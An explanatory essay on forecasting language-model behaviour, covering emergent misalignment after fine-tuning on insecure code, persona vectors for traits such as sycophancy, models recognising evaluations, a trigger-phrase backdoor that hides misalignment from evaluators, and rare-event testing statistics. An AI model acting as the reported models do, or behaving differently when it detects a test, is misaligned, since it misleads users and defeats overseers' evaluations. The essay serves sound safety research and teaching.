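Further training can change a model's behaviour in every conversation, whereas a prompt changes it for only one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, meaning roughly that they expressed harmful aims, while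 the original model gave no such answers.

Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so an architecture diagram would look the same before and after. The training examples weren't enough to predict the result either. In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and a model trained on the same flawed answers didn't become broadly misaligned. The difference seems to come from what the insecure answers implied about their writer.

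Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after this kind of training is broad but uneven, with some questions bringing it out much more than others. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could fit the narrow training data equally well without becoming as misaligned, but found no strong examples. In the BERT experiment, by contrast, networks with nearly the same test accuracy behaved very differently on HANS.

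Zhang and colleagues also report that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, researchers could use the original model to forecast the behaviour of a fine-tuned model that doesn't exist yet. Fine-tuning also changed the model's activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and the unrelated questions, which may partly explain why the effects of narrow training spread.

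### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had already used internal directions to predict such changes. They looked for directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up. To find the direction for sycophancy, they told a model to be sycophantic in some runs and to avoid it in others. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other.

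The resulting vector, v, can help predict the effect of a training set before anyone trains on it. For each prompt in the set, the researchers compared the training answer with the answer that the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = average of (t − u)·v

Here t is the model's internal activity on the training answer, u is its activity on the model's own answer, and v has length one. A large positive value means the training answers are more sycophantic, by this measure, than the model's own, so training on them should make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting u matters because some prompts lead to flattery no matter who answers them.

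The researchers tested the idea on two open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They first measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activity along each vector. This shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. The projection difference, which they could calculate before training, also predicted the trait's strength well.

These are impressive results for predicting behaviour from internals, but the researchers built many of the training sets to bring out these traits to different degrees, and large differences tend to raise correlations. Movement along the vector for one trait also predicted other traits, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.86, so the vectors partly measure a general change for the worse. They predict a model's average level of a trait over a set of questions, but not which conversations will bring it out,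 and someone has to think of the trait first.

Reading the training data would be a poor way to predict a model's behavioural traits. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research in which models passed on traits through data that seemed unrelated to those traits, and another study in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Tests that don't resemble use

An accurate measurement of a model's behaviour in tests can still be a bad forecast if the model behaves differently in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while people scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. But suppose a model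 never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 5 per cent of all other conversations. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of them.

A hidden trigger could have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Its broader misalignment also appeared only with the phrase, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found a well-behaved model.

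Rare behaviour is easy to miss even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If a model does something once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that it never appears in 100 independent tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Evaluators would need roughly 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. In real use, with a million conversations a day, it would happen about 1,000 times daily. Methods that estimate rare outputs from a network's internals could in principle help, but so far they have worked only on small models and single tokens.

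A large number of runs can also make evaluators overconfident. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one prompt in 1,000, but every time on that prompt. Running 100 prompts 30 times each gives 3,000 tests, yet the chance of missing the behaviour is still 90 per cent. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models usually repeat the same recommendation when asked again, so evaluators would often learn more from new prompts than from repeated ones.

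### Should researchers study behaviour first?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should study behaviour in many realistic contexts before looking inside a model for states such as beliefs and intentions. (This is not the Friedman who compressed bracket networks.) Their main reason is that internal evidence often can't distinguish between explanations that predict different behaviour in other contexts. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance and belief could have much the same effects in court, so we would tell them apart by seeing what she does elsewhere, when the stakes are different. Similarly, a classifier that finds a "truth" direction in a model's activity doesn't show whether the model believes something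 or only accepts it.

Electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Neuroscientists had studied them with signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals resemble communication, while prey produces a small, local signal. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Circuit researchers risk missing mechanisms in a similar way if they choose prompts from a single template.

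For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. They propose varying four things:

- the model's weights and standing instructions
- the type and wording of the prompt
- the tools that the model can use
- how much of the earlier conversation it can see

Geng and colleagues (2025) studied a model's views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics. They recorded its stated view and its choice between single-use and reusable utensils. They then had it debate another model or read about the subject, and recorded them again. The stated views and the choices both shifted significantly. The tools, the reading and the other model helped produce the behaviour, and a circuit diagram or trait score for one model would leave them out. The researchers measured the change after it happened, so they didn't test whether anyone could have forecast it.

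Friedman and Duede also recommend "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the claim about it were false. Familiar strings aren't a severe test of whether a bracket network checks nesting, because a network that only counts brackets would pass too. Similarly, 100 conversations without misbehaviour aren't a severe test of the claim that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 conversations.

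One objection is that nobody can run enough severe tests. Ten variations on each of the four features would give 10,000 contexts. Running 3,000 conversations in each would take 30 million conversations, and these still wouldn't cover contexts the researchers hadn't imagined. Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They see the resulting slow progress as an advantage because it discourages people from claiming more than they have tested.

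This is sensible advice for a company deciding whether to release a model for a use it has tested. It doesn't help with a new use, where the company needs some reason to expect the same behaviour. Knowing the mechanism can sometimes give the company that reason, or a reason to expect a change, as when Gurnee and colleagues predicted that "@@" would disrupt line breaks. Friedman and Duede don't reject such work. In their example, researchers learned which signals to try by watching the fish hunt, but still had to examine the nervous system to find the filter.
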